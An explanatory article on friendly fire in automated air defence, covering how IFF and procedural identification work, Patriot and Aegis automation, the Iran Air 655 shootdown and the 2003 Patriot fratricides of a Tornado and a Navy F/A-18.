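# Fratricide in automated air defence: why friend-or-foe identification fails when the sky is full of drones

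## How air defences tell friend from foe and decide to fire

Fratricide, also called friendly fire, means firing on one's own or an ally's forces by mistake. In air defence the victim is usually an aircraft, and the shooter is a missile battery on the ground, a warship or another aircraft. Air defence includes the radars, command posts, missiles and guns that protect troops, ships and cities from air attack. Its crews have little time to decide whether to fire, and their own side's aircraft are often flying in the same area. Over the past half century armed forces have automated part of this work, and some systems can now identify a target and fire at it without a person's approval.

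Nobody knows exactly how common friendly fire is. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, put it at 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the Gulf War of 1991. Old casualty surveys suggested a rate of about 15 to 20 per cent in earlier wars, well above the 2 per cent that military writers had long treated as normal. These figures cover all combat, not just air defence. The finding that friendly fire usually follows a series of other mistakes also applies to air defence. Bad navigation, communication or planning contributes at least as often as misidentification.

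### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Army's air defence manual of December 2020 divides an engagement into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, the engagement itself, and assessment. Other services use different terms for much the same steps.

To detect an object, a radar sends out a pulse and picks up the energy that bounces back. How much comes back depends on the object's radar cross-section, its effective size as a reflector. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) lists a common hobby drone at 0.01 square metres, the area of a square ten centimetres on a side. Such a drone also flies low and slowly, so the radar may miss it or its operators may dismiss it as a bird.

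Successive echoes from one object form a track, the system's running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. The identity is blank at first. According to European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022), a controller with radar alone would see only lines moving across a screen. Several radars may also report the same object, so the system has to decide which reports belong together. This is called track correlation. Tracks are easy to lose or confuse. An airborne radar can sometimes identify an enemy aircraft by following it from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield. But if that aircraft passes close to a friendly one, or behind a mountain, it may be unclear afterwards which echo came from the airfield.

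The defence must now answer two questions, which Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, puts as "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked for more than 35 years on Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system, and related systems. Classification answers the first question, for example "a fighter" or "a cruise missile", and identification answers the second. In 1991 Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France, so classifying one of them correctly did not establish whose it was. A wrong classification can also keep a crew from checking identity, because a crew that believes it is looking at an incoming ballistic missile has little reason to ask whose it is.

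Threat evaluation then determines where the object is heading and when it will arrive, and weapons assignment selects a launcher. A person or the system decides whether to fire. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, but a shoulder-launched Stinger guides itself after launch. Finally, the crew assesses the result and, if time allows, shoots again.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a piece of coursework at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that Patriot takes roughly 20 seconds to detect a target, the crew takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify it, and choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20. That adds up to 50 to 100 seconds before launch. One of the Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews faced flies for three to four minutes in total, and the interceptor needs part of that time for its own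 flight.

### Question and answer

A radar echo doesn't show whose aircraft it came from, so air defences use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query-and-reply system. An interrogator, mounted with the radar antenna and pointing the same way, sends a query towards the track. A transponder on the aircraft replies in all directions, and the interrogator matches the reply to the track by the direction it came from.

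*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, describes the Mark XII, the standard American system of the time. The system sends questions at 1.03 gigahertz and answers at 1.09 gigahertz. In the older, open modes, each question is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them (3, 5 or 8 microseconds) identifies the question. The answer has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different replies. Civil air traffic control uses the same scheme for airliners.

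But anyone can send a pair of pulses, including an enemy who wants friendly aircraft to give away their positions. Mode 4 uses encryption to guard against this. Its question starts with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 more that carry encrypted proof that the questioner is a friend. The transponder ignores the question if the proof fails, and otherwise sends three pulses after one of sixteen possible delays. Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, adds, among other things, a last question before weapon release. Even a transponder on standby can answer it, according to *Mark XIIA IFF*, from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

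### What silence can mean

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would have to guess, record or steal the right answer. Silence is much harder to read. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the study, is blunt on the point: question-and-answer systems are really just friend identifiers, and no reply is not positive evidence of an enemy. An aircraft that does not answer may be any of these:

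- An enemy, who has no valid code.
- A neutral, such as an airliner, which can answer the civil questions but not the encrypted military one.
- A friend with a broken transponder. The Register (2004) reported that the British defence ministry linked the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado to a Patriot battery in 2003 to a failure of the aircraft's IFF.
- A friend who has switched it off. Pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done this over Vietnam, for fear that any question, even a friendly one, would make the transponder reveal them.
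- A friend with the wrong code. Codes change regularly, and on the Mark XII somebody had to set them by hand from printed keys. With yesterday's key in place, the transponder rejects a genuine question as false.
- A friend whose signal does not get through. Military users considered the Mark XII easy to jam.
- A friend who never had a transponder. Many small drones carry none, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01* notes. This is the American joint doctrine for air and missile defence, in an edition from before 2023.

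The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are flying. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft are flying and 5 per cent of them, or ten, fail to answer an identification query. If ten enemy aircraft are also silent, a silent track is as likely to be a friend as a foe. If there are only two, five in six silent tracks are friends. The side that dominates the air with its own aircraft therefore has the least reason to treat silence as a sign of hostility. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the same conclusion for wars in which the United States has overwhelming air superiority.

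### What fills the gap

When an aircraft does not answer an identification query, the defence relies on other evidence, much of it from procedural identification. The airspace plan sets where, when, how high and in what direction friendly aircraft should fly, and the defence presumes that aircraft following the plan are friendly. It may presume that an aircraft breaking the plan is hostile unless there is positive evidence that it is friendly.

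Corridors are the standard example of identifying aircraft by whether they follow a rule. Friendly pilots must stay out of a strip of sky covered by surface-to-air missiles, except along set lanes. This is an unreliable test of allegiance because a lost or damaged friendly aircraft may break the rule, and an enemy can watch where friendly aircraft cross and follow them in. Planners therefore have to move the corridors often, and each move risks leaving a pilot or battery crew with an old map. Flight plans also depend on everyone having the current version. In 1991 the US Navy and Air Force struggled to send each other the daily order listing all missions, because their radios were not always compatible and the document was enormous.

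Speed, height and heading are available for every track. They help distinguish a jet from a helicopter but are less useful for telling friend from foe, because a friendly pilot returning home flies towards the bases that the battery is guarding, as an attacker would. Crews also treat a whole formation as hostile if one aircraft in it is hostile. This is usually right, but it is badly wrong when the last aircraft in the group is a friendly one chasing the others.

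Unlike IFF, a radar signature can sometimes positively identify an enemy. The spinning fan blades in a jet engine shift the frequency of the radar echo in a pattern that identifies the type of engine, but different aircraft can use the same type, as the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport do. A finer radar could pick out the shape of the airframe, but it would need a catalogue of every aircraft from every angle. People can also confuse aircraft by shape, since the Soviet Su-27 fighter looks like the American F-14 when seen head-on. Modern missiles also reach targets far beyond visual range.

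The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* prefers electronic identification when it is available because it is the fastest and most reliable method, and considers visual and procedural methods less practical. In a real engagement, the crew combines whatever evidence it has.

### Who, or what, gives permission

In semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Bertuccelli calls these management by consent and management by exception. Automatic mode puts the operator in supervisory control, or "on the loop", which means the person watches the machine act and can intervene. Hawley notes that the supervisor gets information about the system through a computer, so the person checking the machine depends on information from that same machine.

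Automation can also enter before the decision to fire. According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, Patriot has separate automatic settings for identification and engagement. A person using semi-automatic engagement may therefore fire on a target that only software has labelled hostile.

The crew works under rules of engagement, the orders that set when a unit may fire and on whose authority. American doctrine separates the authority to identify a track, to prepare an attack on it and to attack it, so a unit authorised to prepare an attack is not automatically authorised to carry it out. Commanders loosen or tighten permission to fire as the situation changes. The U.S. Air Force describes three tools for this: air defence warning conditions, which grade how likely an attack is; fire control orders, which deal with particular targets; and the weapons control status, a standing order with three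 settings.

| Weapons control status | What the crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Free | Anything it has not identified as friendly |
| Tight | Only what it has identified as hostile |
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |

The same silent track, on the same evidence, is thus a legitimate target under "free" and off limits under "tight".

### Saturation

An air defence is saturated when objects arrive faster than it can identify or engage them. In the familiar case, the attacker sends more missiles than the defender has the ammunition to engage. The US Army also expects attackers to mix ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones so that they arrive together from several directions, which stops the defence from concentrating on one sector or one kind of target.

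A crew can fall behind on identification long before its launchers are empty. Suppose it checks tracks one at a time and needs 30 seconds for each, which is towards the middle of Bertuccelli's range. If six tracks arrive every minute, the crew clears two and the backlog grows by four, so twelve are waiting after three minutes. Help from higher headquarters may also come late, because in large battles the identification data can overload the network that carries it to the batteries. Objects flying close together are harder still to identify, since a radar may merge several into one.

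The crew can respond by checking less. One of the US Army's methods of fire for heavy attacks is to shoot and move straight to a new target without waiting to see the result of the last shot. The crew can also let the machine identify targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that automatic identification cuts workload and saves time in a saturated sky, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or accidental protection for the enemy.

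### Two opposite errors

An air defence can mistake a friend for an enemy and shoot it, or mistake an enemy for a friend and let it through. Which error matters more depends on what lies behind the defence. An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target, so in wartime the US Navy has treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could prove otherwise. Over a wide area with several layers of defence, an intruder that gets past one layer meets the next, so the defenders can presume that an unknown aircraft is friendly.

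A little algebra makes the trade visible. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the cost of missing an enemy and *F* the cost of shooting a friend. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*, and firing has one of (1 − *p*)*F*. Firing is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Bertuccelli guesses that a missed missile could kill thousands and that a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten. If *M* is 1,000 and *F* is 10, the threshold is about 1 per cent. A crew that counted only lives would then fire at a track that was 99 per cent likely to be a friend. This calculation is too crude to use as a rule because it leaves out later layers of defence and the damage that friendly fire does to morale and to cooperation between allies. But it explains why a rational crew, told to expect a chemical warhead, might fire on weak evidence.

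With the same quality of evidence, a lower threshold for firing stops more enemies but kills more friends. Only better evidence reduces both missed enemies and friendly deaths. Fear also shifts the threshold, whatever the written rules. In American training exercises, crews of the shortest-range weapons, who cannot fire until an aircraft is very close, made the most identification errors. Gunners who had just come under attack were also more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

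Past some point, therefore, stricter identification rules lead to more deaths than they prevent. After the Gulf War, some critics alleged that over-strict IFF requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Pentagon was not certain, but believed at the time that a surface-to-air missile was responsible. Patriot's record in that war is less open to dispute. Commanders kept its batteries on permanent weapons hold against aircraft. Friendly pilots strayed into the Army's defended zones many times, and no ground battery shot one down, but Patriot also played essentially no part in the defence against Iraqi aircraft.

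## How automatic firing entered air defence, 1970s to 1991

Armed forces began to automate air defence because attacks could arrive faster than people could respond. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the first push in the United States came from the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers then sped up the work. By the 1960s the US Navy was more worried about anti-ship missiles. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recalls in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the Navy expected many of them to reach a group of ships almost at once, and that failures in live firings had shown its existing weapons could not cope. The Navy therefore developed Aegis, a combined radar, computer and missile system for warships.

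Suppose a ship's radar first detects several missiles 27 kilometres away, all flying at 300 metres a second. They will hit in 90 seconds. A crew that spends 30 seconds checking each track will finish the third as the missiles strike, without having fired at anything. Hawley considers the details of a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly.

The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire automatically, under human supervision, against attacks that leave a person no time to respond. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, lists Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx (a gun that protects ships at close range) among the systems that have had such functions for decades.

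### Patriot's borrowed logic

Patriot entered service in January 1984 with a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond Hawk, the earlier missile system, with more help from the computer. Automatic mode was a much bigger step. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the system's firing logic from Safeguard. The claim rests on Hawley's memory of that one remark.

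In the 1970s the United States briefly deployed Safeguard, its first operational defence against ballistic missiles. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. This made sense for a system meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Almost anything falling towards the United States there would be a warhead, there would be hardly any friendly aircraft to hit, and a single miss could let a nuclear weapon through. In the earlier formula, *p* was close to 1, *F* was small and *M* was enormous, so firing was nearly always right.

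Patriot works much lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly jets and airliners. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle" in that setting, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. For example, a rule that labels anything fast and steeply descending as a missile would be safe at the edge of space, because nothing else there behaves that way. Lower down, a friendly jet in a dive might meet the same conditions, and the software would label it a missile without flagging the case as doubtful.

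The operator therefore has to judge the doubtful cases, but Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a person could influence the engagement logic while it ran.

In the late 1970s some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of using Patriot. Hawley worked on the development studies, which supported the opposite view for ordinary air attacks, and when Patriot entered service the guidance was not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode anyway, because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Hawley does not think this was foolish. In a mass missile attack, a crew that distrusts the machine and checks everything can be overwhelmed.

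### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The Aegis radar detects and tracks many objects at once, and the system automatically shares its tracks with other ships. The crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate. In the most manual setting, people identify the tracks and authorise each shot. The weapons researcher Paul Scharre, in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, calls the most automated setting "full auto-special". He considers it acceptable on a crewed ship, where a person supervises the automatic reaction and can turn it off, but far riskier with nobody aboard.

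A ship can also run different weapons at different levels of automation. On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes had one working Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on. Its long-range missiles could be fired only if someone pressed a button authorising the shot and the captain turned a key. That morning Captain Will Rogers turned the key and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with some 290 people aboard. The victims were civilians, so this was misidentification, not fratricide. But because the ship's computers had recorded what the radar and IFF equipment detected, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare those recordings with what the crew believed.

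The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and in May 1987 Iraq had attacked an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. New rules of engagement afterwards allowed American commanders to fire without waiting for the first shot. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civil aircraft shared. Iranian gunboats fired on Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and the ship was fighting them when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late. One of the ship's guns then jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the room where the crew were watching their screens.

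The radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Throughout the flight, its transponder replied only with the code 6760 in Mode III, the mode civil aircraft use. But about three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor announced a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

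The investigators worked out how this could have happened. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but his separate IFF display showed replies from an area that he had to move by hand, and that area stayed near Bandar Abbas. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface of the sea, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport could have reached the ship. The investigators could not confirm which aircraft had sent it. This was a human failure of track correlation. The main Aegis computer, which matches each reply to a track, recorded only the civil code for the airliner. Another crew member then attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen in front of the captain.

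| | The ship's recorded data | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Civil code only | Military code linked to F-14s |
| Height | Climbing, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its airway, about 3 nautical miles from the centre line | Off the usual airline path and moving to attack |

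The mistake about height is the strangest. Until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, the captain heard correct figures. Then a petty officer responsible for passing on track information began to report that it was descending, and he was shouting by the end. His own display would have shown it climbing. The investigators suggested that he might have read out only the distance, which was shrinking, and others took it for height, or that he might have confused the two numbers. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man already convinced that an F-14 was attacking may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. None of these explanations is proven. Another crew member later recalled a height of 7,800 feet, but this matched the recordings only 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

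Nobody caught the error in time. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own console. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this officer. The large screens could not show the aircraft's height.

Other evidence suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer told Rogers it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Crew members on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, thought it was an airliner. The captain of Sides judged it no threat, but partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. The crew of Vincennes repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio and got no answer. The investigators thought its pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and they found that the warnings did not make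 clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, because the ship had picked up no radar signals of the kind a fighter might send. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away, three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreadings mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither the IFF error nor the height error was decisive. Without them, he argued, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified track from a military airfield, flying straight at the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe had a stake in the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus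 Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that he had first told the public, falsely, that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. But his argument deserves an answer, because if it is right, better reading of the displays would not have saved the airliner. The crew would still have presumed that an unidentified aircraft on that course was hostile, and fired.

The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. They were American officers judging fellow officers, and they recommended no punishment, so their favourable verdict on the crew calls for some caution. Their comparison of the recordings with the testimony is more trustworthy because it contradicted the crew's account.

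None of this proves that automatic firing would have been safer. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which people still had to judge. An automatic setting would have had the correct height and IFF reply, but perhaps also the "assumed enemy" label that a person had attached. The section on the ship's automatic settings is blank in the released version of the investigation, so we cannot tell from it what they would have done. The case does show that putting a person in charge of the decision is not enough, because that person can act on false reports while correct data is on a screen a few feet away.

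The investigators recommended adding an option to show height on the large screens, and an IFF display that follows the selected track. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators.

### The Scuds of 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq fired such missiles, known as Scuds, in the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews faced the problem that automatic mode was meant to solve. Semi-automatic mode gave them too little support, so they switched to automatic. Hawley treats that moment as the start of a new era. The mode that the Army had told crews to avoid now appeared to have worked in combat, although critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Theodore Postol, one of these critics, gave evidence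 of high miss rates to a congressional committee in 1992.

Hawley mentions several "close calls" with friendly aircraft during the war, which people attributed to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. He calls the reports anecdotal and gives no dates, units or aircraft, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happened. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, but this is weak evidence that automatic mode was safe around them, because Patriot was on weapons hold against aircraft throughout the war. Such a hold does not protect a friendly jet that the software misclassifies as a ballistic missile.

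*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. It describes an Army culture after the Gulf War of "trusting the system without question". A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the Army did not fully fix the problem in software updates or build the findings into crew training. Officials tended to dismiss operators' mistakes in tests as training problems to fix later, and mostly did not fix them.

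By this account, Patriot seems to have become automated gradually rather than in a single switch in 1991. Each upgrade added some automation, and the crew's work shifted from operating the system to supervising it. The Army kept assessing Patriot as if people still controlled it by hand. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes case in the Patriot programme's documents, although experts on human error had discussed it widely.

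Hawley is the main source for this history, and he had argued for caution from the beginning, so he has a stake in being proved right. But he also gave warnings at the time. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automated air defence and pressed the case, without success, with the people who developed Patriot and its training. The Army later shortened the training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. In Patriot's next major war, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

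## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft because their screens showed one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

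The sky over Iraq was crowded with friendly aircraft. More than 1,000 aircraft flew there every day, according to a UPI (2003) article about Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot. The United States sent up to 40 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar, control van and launchers, and four allied countries sent another 22. In his last e-mail home, White named American Patriot missiles as one of his main worries.

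### False missiles on the screen

Some Patriot crews already knew that their screens were unreliable. Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, described one incident in *Blue On Blue*. He was in the battalion's operations centre in February 2003 when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers later told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

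More often the symbol matched no real object. Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen these ghost missiles before they came to Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them for his superiors, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem before the war, but the Army later admitted in an internal briefing that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

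The crews still had good reason to take the symbols seriously, because intelligence officers expected Iraq to strike first with missiles, perhaps carrying chemical weapons. On 20 March a Patriot battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait. A soldier in the control van told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

### The Tornado

Two nights later, a pair of British Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest public account of the second aircraft's shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

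At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, Kuwait time, the Tornado's pilot had just begun his descent. A Patriot crew nearby were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and instantly killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

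Patriot's software identifies a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, making them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

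The lack of a reply to identification queries had already helped to produce the missile symbol. A crew that saw the symbol, sent a query and heard nothing may have felt that it had two signs of an enemy, but it was partly counting the same evidence twice.

The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft also logged no fault. Early press accounts blamed the two airmen for failing to switch the equipment on, but the board rejected this because there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure to follow if their IFF failed, but they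 could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The Patriot battery was working alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared. The board thought that, with that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

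The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simple unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor and suspected that poor communications had made the codes harder to get. The codes may not have saved the Tornado, however, because if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait. But the board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights. It criticised the planning, saying the Tornado might have flown a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries stood and where their missiles could reach.

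The board also thought that waiting briefly would probably have saved the aircraft, because its path was about to change and the software would then have relabelled it. But the crew had learned in training to engage early and trust the system. Hawley wrote in his 2007 review that they had under ten seconds to decide. The board, which had better access to the evidence, put it at about a minute. Hawley does not explain the difference, which matters because a crew with a minute can at least ask a neighbouring unit a question.

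The American inquiry concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced punishment, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied a method that treats safety as a property of how the parts of a system interact. On this view, a system can be dangerous even when every part is reliable. The Tornado case fits rather well. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, and the software correctly applied the criteria that people had given it. Only the transponder had broken, and there was a procedure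 for that. The method is better at finding contributory causes than at ranking them.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a statement from Central Command, the American headquarters running the war, in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board found that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site.

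According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery was preparing to fire and that the pilot averted disaster by shooting first. If both reports are right, the pilot may have survived because he mistook the Patriot's radar for an enemy's.

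A radar lock warns a pilot that somebody may be about to shoot, but doesn't prove who. Many allied crews were locked onto by Patriots and did not shoot back. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that aircrews dropped chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvred hard and made frantic calls to the airborne radar planes to get the Patriot to break its lock. The F-16 pilot fired his weapon manually on the evidence of a lock, a day after a Patriot had killed two allied airmen. The one anti-radiation missile on record as hitting a Patriot in this war was American, since Iraq fired none.

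### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. The method they chose was to put the launchers on standby. As Hawley explains, this let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to shoot. Whether a missile left the launcher now depended on two settings:

| Launchers | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
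| On standby | Nothing fires | Nothing fires |
| Ready | The system fires if an operator authorises it | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

With the launchers on standby, the two modes look alike from outside. The difference appears only when somebody moves the launchers to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, with another F/A-18 in the lead. They were flying over the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad where intelligence officers had predicted chemical missile attacks on the advancing troops.

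The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from Central Command's summary of its inquiry. One Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. Each report made the other units more confident that the track was a missile.

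The second battery's report should have added less confidence than it did, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. Suppose each battery reports a false missile once in a thousand cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million cases, but if the same fault causes the errors in both, this will happen once in a thousand, and the second report adds nothing.

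Riggs's unnamed sources said the crew of the second battery, Echo, saw a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own position. The symbol looked more credible than any false track they had seen. The tactical director, the officer handling the engagement at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

Hawley says the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had already classified a track as one, so the system fired as soon as the first launcher was ready. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers, and the crew would still have had to decide whether to fire. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

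The operators could have called up the target's speed, which would have shown whether it was flying like a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, two missiles were in the air before anyone could check. The crews saw the target disappear and celebrated.

Investigators never fully settled what the missiles were aimed at. Central Command said the crews mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and Hawley said the same in 2007. By 2017 he was saying instead that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no object. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In Hawley's later account, it searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators had mistaken a jet for something much faster, and Riggs reported that none of the battalion's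 data recorders was working.

The two versions call for different fixes. A valid IFF reply might have corrected the error if the software mislabelled a real aircraft. But if the track was a phantom, there was no aircraft at that position to reply to a query, however well White's transponder worked.

White's companion, flying the lead F/A-18, narrowly escaped. Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the jet's classification change from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. Its officers had an order to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire on its own, but its officers did not believe the display. Riggs had left the unit by then and relied on sources for both stories, so they are weaker evidence than what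 he saw himself. If they are accurate, people using the same equipment could reject its errors when they had time or a fresh reason for doubt.

### Three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force studied Patriot's performance. Its full report is secret, but it published a summary. The task force considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

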